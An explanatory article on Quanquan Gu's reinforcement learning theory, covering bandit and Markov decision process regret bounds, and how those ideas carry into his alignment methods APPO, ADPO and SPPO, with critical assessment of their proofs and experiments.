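# Quanquan Gu's reinforcement learning theory and its use in his alignment methods

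## Gu's earlier research and the ideas it supplied

Quanquan Gu is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who works on the theory of machine learning and, more recently, on training methods for large language models. Before 2024 his group mostly proved theorems about learning algorithms, many of them in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to choose. Two lines of work from 2024 apply such ideas to alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people want. The algorithms APPO and ADPO reduce the number of human labels used in training, and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) trains a model through a game against itself.

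Gu received his PhD from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2014 and now leads the UCLA Artificial General Intelligence Lab. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 244 publications under his name. The first of these on aligning language models date from 2024.

Developers commonly align a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. In this vocabulary the language model is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action, and an action is a whole response. The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that y beats y′ with probability σ(r(x,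 y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A policy that chased the learned score alone could drift into odd text on which the reward model is wrong. The training objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before RLHF:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π are from those of π_ref, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. The best policy for this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that formula for the score gives r = β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry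 model and fits the language model to the human comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods need a lot of human preference data, as Ji, He and Gu (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*.

### Bandits and linear Markov decision processes

The simplest problem in Gu's theoretical work is the bandit. In each round the learner picks one action and sees a noisy reward for that action only. Regret is the total reward the learner loses compared with always choosing the best action. If regret after T rounds grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

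In a linear contextual bandit, each action has a known vector x of d features, and its expected reward is the inner product of x with an unknown vector θ*. The learner estimates θ* by regression and computes an uncertainty width for each action, √(xᵀU⁻¹x), where U is the sum of the outer products of the feature vectors seen so far, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. The better the past data cover the direction of x, the smaller the width. When the feedback compares two actions, the same formula applies to the difference between their feature vectors.

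The standard way to use these widths is optimism. The learner computes an upper confidence bound for each action, equal to the estimated reward plus a multiple c of the width, and picks the action with the highest bound. As long as the bounds hold, the loss in that round is at most 2c times the width of the chosen action. The learner can therefore lose much only when it is uncertain about the action it chooses, and taking that action gives it information in that uncertain direction.

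This uncertainty can be large in only a limited number of rounds. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) uses a lemma that, for feature vectors of length at most one, limits the sum of the squared widths over any k rounds to 2d · log((λ + k)/λ). If each of those rounds has a width of at least Γ, the sum is at least kΓ², so k cannot exceed roughly d/Γ², up to a logarithm, however long the run is. Geometrically, each observation in a poorly covered direction improves the coverage of that direction, and a d-dimensional space has only d independent directions.

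In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action also changes the state that the learner faces next, and an episode lasts H steps. When there are too many states to visit, theorists need some structure that lets the learner apply what it learns in one state to others. In a linear MDP, the probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a is ⟨φ(s, a), θ(s′)⟩, where φ is a known map to d features and θ is unknown. Expected future reward is then linear in φ under every policy, so regression can estimate it. A linear mixture MDP is instead a weighted combination of d known basic models of the environment, and the learner has to find only the weights.

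In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári proved a regret bound of Õ(dH√T) for linear mixture MDPs, where T counts all steps and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on dH√T in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was larger by a factor of √H. The improvement came from using confidence widths that depend on the variance of the noise instead of its largest possible size, and a regression that gives noisy observations less weight. The simple form of the bound requires d ≥ H and T ≥ d⁴H² + d³H³, which is two million steps when d = H = 10.

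The corresponding result for linear MDPs took longer. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) achieved regret of Õ(d√(H³K)) over K episodes, which is the same rate, since T = HK. The full bound also includes a term d⁷H⁸. With d = H = 10 and constants ignored, the main term exceeds this one only after about 10²⁵ episodes. The theorem therefore establishes how regret grows in the long run but gives little information about regret over any number of episodes a computer could run.

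Both bounds describe the worst case, in which the best action may be barely better than the next. The sub-optimality gap, written Δ, is the smallest difference in reward between a best action and any action that is not best (in an MDP, reward here includes expected future reward). Assuming Δ is positive, He, Zhou and Gu reanalysed two existing optimistic algorithms and replaced the √T in their regret bounds with logarithmic terms. They proved a bound of Õ(d³H⁵ log T / Δ) for linear MDPs and a similar one with log³T for linear mixture MDPs. In the proof, they grouped mistakes by size into bands, from Δ to 2Δ, from 2Δ to 4Δ and so on. A large mistake requires large uncertainty, so the counting argument limits the number of mistakes in each band to an amount proportional to 1/size². Multiplying that number by the size of the mistakes gives a regret bound for each band proportional to 1/size,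 so the band of smallest mistakes contributes most to the total. The corresponding lower bound is of order dH/Δ, so the upper and lower bounds still differ widely in their dependence on d and H. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) continues work on the question, using the same definition of the gap.

For bandits, the group then removed the dependence on T. In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) studied a different problem, rewards that are only approximately linear. Small systematic errors accumulate if the regression uses every observation, so their algorithm learns only from rounds whose width is at least a threshold Γ. They proved there are at most 16d · log(3LB/Γ)/Γ² such rounds, where L and B bound the lengths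 of the feature vectors and of θ*. For d = 10, Γ = 0.1 and L = B = 1, the bound is about 54,000 rounds, regardless of the run's length.

The rounds that the algorithm skips add no regret. When Γ is proportional to Δ/√d, up to logarithms, the possible loss in a skipped round is less than Δ. Any action that is not best loses at least Δ, so the chosen action must be a best one. Total regret is therefore Õ(d²/Δ) for a run of any length. This guarantee holds with high probability, rather than on average over all runs, and the algorithm has to know Δ in advance. Zhang and colleagues showed that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves the same result without knowing Δ. APPO uses this selection rule to decide when to ask a human for a label.

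### Preference feedback and games

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a numerical rating. The contextual dueling bandit models this kind of feedback. In each round, the learner sees a context, picks two actions, and observes which one wins. In the versions closest to Gu's alignment work, each action has a linear score, and the difference between the two scores determines each action's probability of winning.

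In *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Di, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved a regret bound that grows with the square root of the total variance of the comparisons. A comparison between two equal actions is a coin flip and has the maximum variance, 1/4, while a lopsided comparison has variance near zero. If the better action always wins, the bound is Õ(d), the regret from exploring each of the d dimensions once. In the worst case, it is Õ(d√T) over T rounds, which matches a known lower bound for problems with very many actions.

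Scores rely on a strong assumption about how preferences relate to one another. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives the usual formal statement, called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Under Bradley-Terry, if A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, then A beats C 90% of the time. Both assume a single underlying order of the items, as *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) makes explicit.

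A group's preferences can easily violate this assumption. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. In milder violations, an order exists but the margins are irregular. *Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity* (2022), which Gu wrote with Hao Lou, Tao Jin, Yue Wu, Pan Xu and Farzad Farnoud, covers ranking items without that assumption. SPPO goes further and allows cycles.

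When preferences form a cycle, no single answer is best. Game theory instead offers a random mixture of answers that no opponent can beat more than half the time. The group had already studied games with a changing state in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (Chen, Zhou and Gu, 2021), which extended the linear mixture MDP to two players who move at the same time, one trying to raise a total reward and the other trying to lower it. A player's policy in such a game is judged against the best response, the policy that does best against a fixed opponent.

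Simple learning rules can fail to reach equilibrium in games. When one player adjusts x to raise the product xy and the other adjusts y to lower it, both following their gradients in small steps, they circle the equilibrium at zero and slowly spiral away from it. An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and moves using that gradient, which makes the players spiral inward in this example. Huizhuo Yuan, Chris Junchi Li, Gu and colleagues studied these methods in *Optimal Extragradient-Based Algorithms for Stochastic Variational Inequalities with Separable Structure* (2023). The circling matters for SPPO because a guarantee about the average of all policies in a run does not automatically cover the last one.

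### Nonconvex optimization

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a point with zero gradient is its minimum. A policy's expected reward, as a function of the policy's parameters, generally does not have such a shape. Convergence guarantees for nonconvex problems therefore usually establish only that the algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. Such a point may be a good policy, a mediocre local optimum or a saddle point. The theory measures how much data the algorithm needs to reach it.

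*An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Xu, Gao and Gu, 2019) studies policy gradient methods, which run the current policy, estimate the gradient of the reward from the resulting trajectories, and update the policy along that gradient. It proves that a variance-reduced version needs O(1/ε^(5/3)) trajectories to reach a stationary point with tolerance ε, while the best earlier result was O(1/ε²). If the constants are equal, a tolerance of 0.001 takes 100,000 trajectories instead of a million.

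Variance reduction saves data by reusing old gradient estimates. The algorithm in *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) starts each cycle with a large batch of trajectories, which gives a good gradient estimate. Later steps draw small batches and use them only to estimate how the gradient has changed since the previous step. These trajectories come from the new policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them to estimate the old policy's gradient. The weights can vary widely, but Xu, Gao and Gu showed that their variance stays small while the two policies' parameters are close together, which makes it safe to reuse the old estimates. The algorithm returns a point picked at random from the whole run, as is common in nonconvex theory. The theory gives no separate guarantee for the last point, which a practitioner would normally keep.

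### Neural networks and pseudo-labels

Linear theory can extend to very wide neural networks, because gradient descent can fit the data while hardly changing any single weight. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters around their random starting values. Gu studied how wide a network must be for guarantees of this kind to hold in papers including *How Much Over-Parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2021), written with Zixiang Chen, Yuan Cao and Difan Zou.

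NeuralUCB, introduced by Dongruo Zhou and colleagues in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), applies this idea to bandits. It predicts the reward with a neural network and computes the uncertainty width from the network's gradient instead of the feature vector. The matrix U then has a row and a column for every parameter of the network, so inverting it takes a lot of computation. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) reduces this computation by using only the output of the last hidden layer to calculate the widths.

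The theorems still require networks far wider than those used in practice. Oh, Park and Paik (2025) report in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* that earlier analyses needed a width of order T¹⁴, where T is the number of rounds, and they reduced it to about T⁶. Ignoring constants, that is still a trillion units per layer for a run of only 100 rounds. These theorems make it plausible that uncertainty estimates from a trained network can guide exploration, but they do not guarantee that such estimates are reliable for a language model.

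Gu's group also studied self-training, in which a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on those labels, called pseudo-labels. This process may reinforce the model's mistakes. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2022), by Spencer Frei, Difan Zou, Zixiang Chen and Gu, examines conditions under which it improves a weak classifier. A 2023 paper by Yiwen Kou, Chen, Cao and Gu analyses pseudo-labelling in a case study. ADPO later uses pseudo-labels for the comparisons it does not send to a human.

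### From theory papers to alignment papers

Gu lists reinforcement learning theory and language models side by side in his biographies but does not explain how one shaped the other. Any claim that one influenced the other is an inference from authorship and citations.

Gu's theory and alignment papers share authors. Jiafan He, for example, began a PhD under Gu in 2019 and co-wrote both the logarithmic regret and APPO papers. The author names in the table come from ML Anthology and Gu's own list. The table includes SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), an alignment method that Gu presented at the University of British Columbia in February 2024. In SPIN, according to CAIDA's *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), a model learns to tell human-written responses from those of its own earlier versions.

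| Co-author | Theory with Gu | Alignment with Gu |
|---|---|---|
| Jiafan He | Logarithmic regret, linear MDPs, data selection in bandits | APPO and ADPO |
| Kaixuan Ji | Linear mixture MDPs with adversarial rewards | APPO and ADPO, SPIN, SPPO |
| Yue Wu | Ranking, contextual dueling bandits | SPPO |
| Huizhuo Yuan | Extragradient methods | SPIN, SPPO |
| Zixiang Chen | Two-player Markov games, wide networks, self-training | SPIN |

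The SPIN paper's title, about turning weak language models into strong ones, closely resembles that of the self-training paper, which is about doing the same for weak learners and which Chen also co-wrote. Still, researchers can change subject without reusing their earlier theorems, so shared authorship alone is weak evidence that the earlier work supplied ideas for the later work.

Ji and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues for the rule for when to query, Di and colleagues for the method of estimating scores from comparisons, and He, Zhou and Gu, among others, for the sub-optimality gap. All three papers come from Gu's group. APPO's rule for updating its policy comes from outside the group, from an algorithm that Cai and colleagues published in 2020.

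## Active queries: using regret analysis to limit human labels

Ji and colleagues treat RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit with linear scores. The prompt is the context, and two candidate responses are the actions. The learner may choose not to ask a human to label a comparison, so the analysis tracks query complexity, the number of labels requested, separately from regret.

Regret here counts only the first response of each pair. Ji and colleagues justify this by noting that a user who sees several responses takes the preferred one. Their algorithm draws the second response at random from all possible responses, so counting it too would make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

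### How APPO works

In each round, APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization) goes through these steps:

1. Estimate θ*, the vector behind the linear scores, from the comparisons that people have labelled so far, using a regularized form of logistic regression.
2. Draw a baseline response y₂ uniformly at random. For every response y, estimate how far its score exceeds that of y₂, and add c times the uncertainty width of the pair. The result, capped at 1, is the optimistic advantage D̂(x, y).
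3. Let y₁ be the response with the largest optimistic advantage, and compute the width of the pair (y₁, y₂).
4. If the width is at most a threshold Γ, output y₁, request no label and change nothing.
5. Otherwise, draw a new y₁ from the current policy and ask a human to compare it with y₂. Then multiply the policy's probability of each response by exp(η · D̂(x, y)), where η is a learning rate, and renormalise.

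With Γ = 0, APPO would request a label in every round, and its regret would be Õ(d√T). Ji and colleagues prove that if Γ is of order Δ/√d, then with high probability regret is at most Õ(d²/Δ) and query complexity is at most Õ(d²/Δ²). Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. An earlier regret bound by Sekhari and colleagues grows with the square of the number of actions. Wang and colleagues reached the same query complexity in 2023, but their algorithm has to solve an intractable optimization problem over all plausible reward functions.

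The theorem assumes linear scores, known features and a positive gap Δ, which the user must know in advance to set Γ. Ji and colleagues suggest finding Δ by grid search. They defend the gap by arguing that people cannot distinguish responses of nearly equal quality, so near-best responses may count as best. They report that the smallest difference in reward in the UltraFeedback preference dataset is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. But that figure covers only the pairs in one dataset, and the theorem requires the gap to hold for every response to every prompt. Small edits can make a response slightly worse, so some responses will probably fall just below any line between "best" and "not best".

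### The proof

The proof first bounds how often the uncertainty can be large. The lemma that Zhang and colleagues used to count informative rounds also bounds the number of human labels. In the earlier example (d = 10, Γ = 0.1 and LB = 1), the bound is about 54,000 labels.

This step has a gap as published. APPO tests the width of one pair but draws a new y₁ and labels a different pair, which may be much less uncertain. The lemma assumes that the labelled pair is the wide one. Labelling the tested pair would fix the count, and optimism alone would then bound the loss, without any policy update. The update mainly brings APPO closer to the policy optimization methods that developers use.

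Rounds without a label add no regret, for the same reason as in Zhang and colleagues' bandit. Di and colleagues' analysis of dueling bandits bounds the error in the estimate of θ*. The theorem sets Γ so that the possible loss, at most 2cΓ, is smaller than Δ, so y₁ must be a best response.

This argument works only if the policy chooses its responses deterministically. Ji and colleagues point out, about earlier guarantees, that a policy that picks a best response half the time and a response worse by Δ the other half will keep losing an average of Δ/2 per round. Language models normally sample their responses, so they can have the same problem.

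In labeled rounds, some of the loss comes from the optimistic advantages, which overstate the true ones by an amount that the widths control. Random sampling adds fluctuations. The policy also lags behind the response that currently looks best, and the proof bounds this lag by adapting a lemma from a 2022 paper on policy optimization by He and colleagues. The lemma treats the exponential update as mirror descent, a form of gradient ascent that measures the distance between policies by KL divergence. In each round, the lag is at most 2η plus 1/η times the amount by which the update reduces the policy's divergence from the best policy. These reductions add up to at most the initial divergence, which is at most log|A| when the policy starts uniform over |A| responses. All these losses grow with the square root of the number of labels, and the first step has already bounded that number.

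Ji and colleagues describe their regret bound as independent of the number of actions, but it still depends on log|A|, which the tilde notation omits. If a response consists of 500 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 32,000, log|A| is about 5,200. With the same d, Γ and LB as above, the lag term then allows a total regret of about 47,500. Regret is at most 1 per round, so making the worst possible choice in all 54,000 labelled rounds would produce little more regret than that. With ten possible responses, the term would be about 1,000.

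A threshold of 0.1 also understates the bound. For ten features, a gap of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof give a threshold Γ of about 0.00004, which raises the bound to hundreds of billions of labels. The theorem shows how the number of labels needed grows as d increases or Δ shrinks, but the bound is too large to use for setting a labelling budget.

It also matters that scores are restricted to a narrow range. When one response is far better than the other, people nearly always choose it, so their choice reveals little about how much better it is. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can hurt optimistic algorithms other than APPO. In one example, the algorithm compares its candidates with a baseline that is usually terrible. Both good candidates beat the baseline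 almost every time, so the labels do not show which candidate is better, and the algorithm may keep losing reward for a number of rounds that is exponential in the range of scores. APPO's random baseline would often be terrible too. APPO's theorem avoids the problem by capping scores at 1, and the constants hidden in its bounds grow quickly if that cap rises.

### ADPO replaces the width with a margin

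A language model's rewards need not be linear in known features, so Ji and colleagues could not use the uncertainty width directly. Their practical method, ADPO (Active Direct Preference Optimization), starts from the reward implied by DPO, r_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). For each pair of responses in a fixed dataset, it computes the margin |r_θ(x, y₁) − r_θ(x, y₂)|. If the margin is at most a threshold γ, ADPO requests the human label. Otherwise it uses a pseudo-label that marks the response with the higher implied reward as the winner. ADPO then takes a DPO gradient step on the whole batch, using both kinds of label.

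With γ = 1.3, as in the main experiment, ADPO doesn't request a label for a pair if the model gives one response more than a 79% chance of winning. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so every margin is zero and ADPO requests every label. As training widens the margins, ADPO requests fewer labels.

The width in APPO depends on which comparisons the learner has already seen, while the margin in ADPO depends on what the model currently predicts, so the margin does not measure how much the model has left to learn. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that longer answers always win. Given a long, false answer and a short, correct one, it may favour the false answer by a large margin. ADPO then requests no label, and the pseudo-label trains the model to prefer the false answer even more strongly. Conversely, the margin between two equally good answers should stay near zero however many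 similar pairs people have labelled.

There is still a case for small margins. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative comparisons to label because they are the most ambiguous. It uses this idea to derive a bound on the number of labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label's information about a score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins. This is largest at p = 1/2, but at p = 0.79 it is still two thirds of the maximum. A confidently wrong model also has the wrong p, so this calculation cannot detect its mistake.

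### What the experiments found

Ji and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters, Zephyr-Beta and Zephyr-Gemma. They simulated the queries by revealing existing labels. Zephyr-Beta's labels came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings GPT-4 produced, so the experiment did not test how ADPO works with human annotators. The benchmark average in the table covers ARC and HellaSwag, which test commonsense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use GPT-4 models to judge open-ended answers.

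| Model and training | Labels | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta, before preference training | 0 | 59.79 | 6.39 | 4.59% |
| Zephyr-Beta, DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 | 13.57% |
| Zephyr-Beta, ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 | 12.67% |
| Zephyr-Gemma, before preference training | 0 | 61.13 | 5.59 | 0.13% |
| Zephyr-Gemma, DPO | 6,751 | 64.67 | 5.72 | 10.70% |
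| Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 | 6.51 | 15.85% |

For Zephyr-Beta, ADPO used about a quarter of the labels and scored three points higher than DPO on the benchmark average. Most of that gain came from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 45.15 to 52.25. ADPO scored slightly lower than DPO on the two tests of open-ended answers, which are closer to what preference training is for. For Zephyr-Gemma, it scored higher than DPO on both tests.

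These label counts probably overstate the saving. DPO's scores on the three benchmarks had almost stopped rising after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, so a shorter DPO run might have done nearly as well as the full one. The paper also doesn't test ADPO with the same number of labels requested for randomly chosen pairs, so it is hard to tell how much the margin rule contributed.

In an ablation, Ji and colleagues trained Zephyr-Beta with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. DPO averaged 61.60. ADPO averaged between 61.37 and 61.58 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels when it discarded the pairs with large margins, and 63.33 with 32,000 labels when it gave those pairs pseudo-labels instead. Selecting pairs by margin thus preserved DPO's performance with about a third fewer labels, and the improvement over DPO came from the pseudo-labels, which are not part of APPO's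 theorem.

Raising γ from 1.0 to 1.8 increased requests for real labels from 16,000 to 43,000 but lowered the average benchmark score from 64.26 to 62.08. Training a model on its own predictions evidently helps on these benchmarks, especially TruthfulQA, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the model learned people's preferences. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO does not apply directly to ADPO, because ADPO is built on DPO, and leave a theory of ADPO to future work.

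### Later methods for choosing comparisons

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) return to a width much closer to APPO's. They represent each response by the gradient of its implied reward with respect to the model's weights, an idea from neural bandits. A pair has a large width if the difference between its two gradients points in a direction that earlier labelled pairs have not covered. To limit computation, they take gradients only for LoRA weights and project them at random onto 8,192 dimensions. Their error bound applies to fully connected networks with wide enough layers, and they argue that it extends to the transformers they trained.

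In each iteration, ActiveDPO selected 50 of 3,000 pairs to label. On summarization and question answering, with three models of two to seven billion parameters, it generally earned higher rewards than random selection and two other active methods. A reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiments measure agreement with that model more directly than agreement with people.

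One rival method favoured pairs with large predicted differences in reward, the opposite of ADPO's rule. Lin and colleagues explain that this can work early in training because some of the large predicted differences are then mistakes that ADPO would miss but a label can correct. Later, most such predictions are right, so labels for them add little. The rival method did worse than random selection on one of the models.

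Researchers still disagree about which pairs to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with large predicted differences in quality, and reports matching or beating standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. This need not contradict the case for near-ties, since they may be more informative for training a reward model, while clear contrasts may give a language model better examples to imitate.

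Any such method also has to beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that selects prompts with uncertain outputs and then picks pairs with large margins, on models of up to seven billion parameters. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. It helped one small model, Gemma-2B, avoid occasional collapses in general ability. The paper did not test ADPO's rule or gradient widths, but its results show why it matters that the ADPO experiments lack a random baseline.

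### Regret with a KL penalty

APPO's theorem considers only reward, whereas RLHF and DPO maximise reward minus a KL penalty. From 2024, Gu and his co-authors developed a regret theory for this penalised objective. In that theory, regret measures how far a policy's objective value falls below that of the optimal policy, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).

The penalty reduces the loss from small errors. Without it, a learner that misjudges scores by ε may choose the wrong action and lose about ε. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the scores, and the objective is flat near its maximum, so the loss is proportional to ε²/β. For example, if two responses are equally good and equally likely under π_ref, and β = 0.1, a learner that overrates one of them by 0.01 picks it 52.5% of the time and loses only 0.000125. After n observations the error is typically about 1/√n, so the loss per round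 shrinks like 1/√n without the penalty and like 1/n with it. Over T rounds, the total loss is of order √T without the penalty and log T with it.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses this curvature to show that, once ε is small, a learner can come within ε of the best penalised value with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The result requires π_ref to cover the possible responses well. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes that condition and proves logarithmic regret for an optimistic algorithm. The proof sums squared widths, whereas earlier proofs summed the widths themselves. For linear rewards, the sum of squared widths also limits the number of labels in APPO.

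The 2025 theorem assumes numerical rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) covers comparisons without an optimism bonus, but its regret bound contains the factor exp(2/β), which is about 485 million when β = 0.1.

In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a bandit with K actions and no context. They proved that regret has an upper bound of order (K/β) · log²T and a lower bound of order (K/β) · log T, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Both bounds hold only when β is at least √(K/T). Under a weaker penalty, regret grows like √(KT), as it does with no penalty. For a million rounds and β = 0.1, the logarithmic rate requires at most 10,000 actions. Li and Yan cite β values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by RLHF, which would allow only 100 to 400 actions.

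A language model can give far more responses than that, so a useful theorem has to assume some structure in the rewards. The 2025 bound depends on the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a learner that has fitted the old data can still predict new data badly. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves a bound that is polynomial in log T and does not depend explicitly on this dimension.

The comparator in all these results is easier to match than the one in APPO's theorem, because it sometimes chooses worse responses. Ji, Zhao and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the penalised objective may not have optimal regret in the ordinary sense. If two responses differ in score by 0.1, π_ref gives them equal probability, and β = 0.1, the comparator picks the worse response 27% of the time. A learner that matches it perfectly has zero penalised regret, but over a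 million rounds it gets about 27,000 less reward than one that always picks the better response.

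## SPPO: from a theorem about repeated games to a training loss

APPO and ADPO assume that each response has a score and that people tend to prefer the higher-scoring response. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their method, SPPO, needs only the probability that one response beats another, and it allows for cyclic preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

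Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. As with the three judges' rankings earlier, no set of scores fits this cycle. If a Bradley-Terry model is trained on every pair equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

It is less clear how often human preferences behave like this. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed inconsistent choices in 1969. They also cite a 2023 finding by Munos and colleagues that a model comparing two responses directly predicts preferences more accurately than one that scores each response separately. This is only indirect evidence of cycles, because reading both responses together may improve predictions for other reasons.

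### The preference game

Let P(y ≻ y′|x) be the probability that response y beats y′ on prompt x. The win rate of y against a policy π, P(y ≻ π|x), is the average of that probability over responses y′ drawn from π. The probability that policy π beats policy π′, P(π ≻ π′), is the average of P(y ≻ π′|x) over prompts x and responses y drawn from π.

In SPPO's game, two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that its response wins. The two payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. SPPO looks for the policy with the best worst case:

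π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium policy, or von Neumann winner. The game is symmetric, so both players can use π*, and each then wins half the time. In the example, π* gives each response a probability of one third. Any response played against it wins (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 50% of the time, counting a response against itself as a tie.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if scores do explain the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that maximises the score. SPPO's game has no KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, so the equilibrium policy would always give the top response. Swamy and colleagues argue that a random mixture avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. That is true when preferences form a cycle, but if A and B are the only two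 responses and 51% of people prefer A, the equilibrium always gives A. The equilibrium protects a policy from losing to a majority, but it does not give minorities a proportional share of the responses.

Gu's group had already used self-play in SPIN. The opponent in SPIN is the model from the previous iteration, which generates answers meant to resemble human-written ones, and training settles only when the model matches the human data. SPIN therefore needs human-written answers but no preference labels, whereas SPPO needs a judge of preferences but no human-written answers.

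### From the multiplicative weights update to a loss

SPPO starts from the multiplicative weights update, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). The learner plays the same game many times. After each round it sees how well every action would have done against the opponent's move, multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its result, and renormalises. Their earlier *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) gave a version of the update and used rock-paper-scissors as an example, where a tie counts as one half.

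In SPPO the opponent is the current policy itself. With a learning rate η, the update is

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t|x)) / Z_t(x)

where Z_t(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. APPO's update has the same exponential form, with optimistic advantages instead of win rates. The formula is also the best policy for the KL-penalised objective of RLHF if the reward is the win rate, the reference policy is π_t and β = 1/η. Each round of SPPO thus penalises movement away from the previous policy, and the reference moves along with training.

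The table shows one update with η = 1 for the three responses. A's win rate, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.53.

| Response | Old probability | Win rate against the old policy | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.514 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.274 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.212 |

C's probability grows by the largest proportion because C beats A, the most common response. A's probability also rises, although it is only one third at equilibrium, and the new policy is slightly further from equilibrium than the old one. The convergence theorem applies to the average of many such policies.

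A program can apply this update to three responses, but a language model cannot store a separate weight for every possible text. Wu and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of both sides:

log(π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t|x) − log Z_t(x)

The equation gives the amount by which each response's log-probability should change. They turn it into a regression problem and train the new policy π to minimise the average squared error over responses drawn from π_t:

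E[(log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − η · P(y ≻ π_t|x) + log Z_t(x))²]

If this loss is zero on every response, the policy matches the exact update. In practice the model trains on a small sample of responses and has to generalise to the rest.

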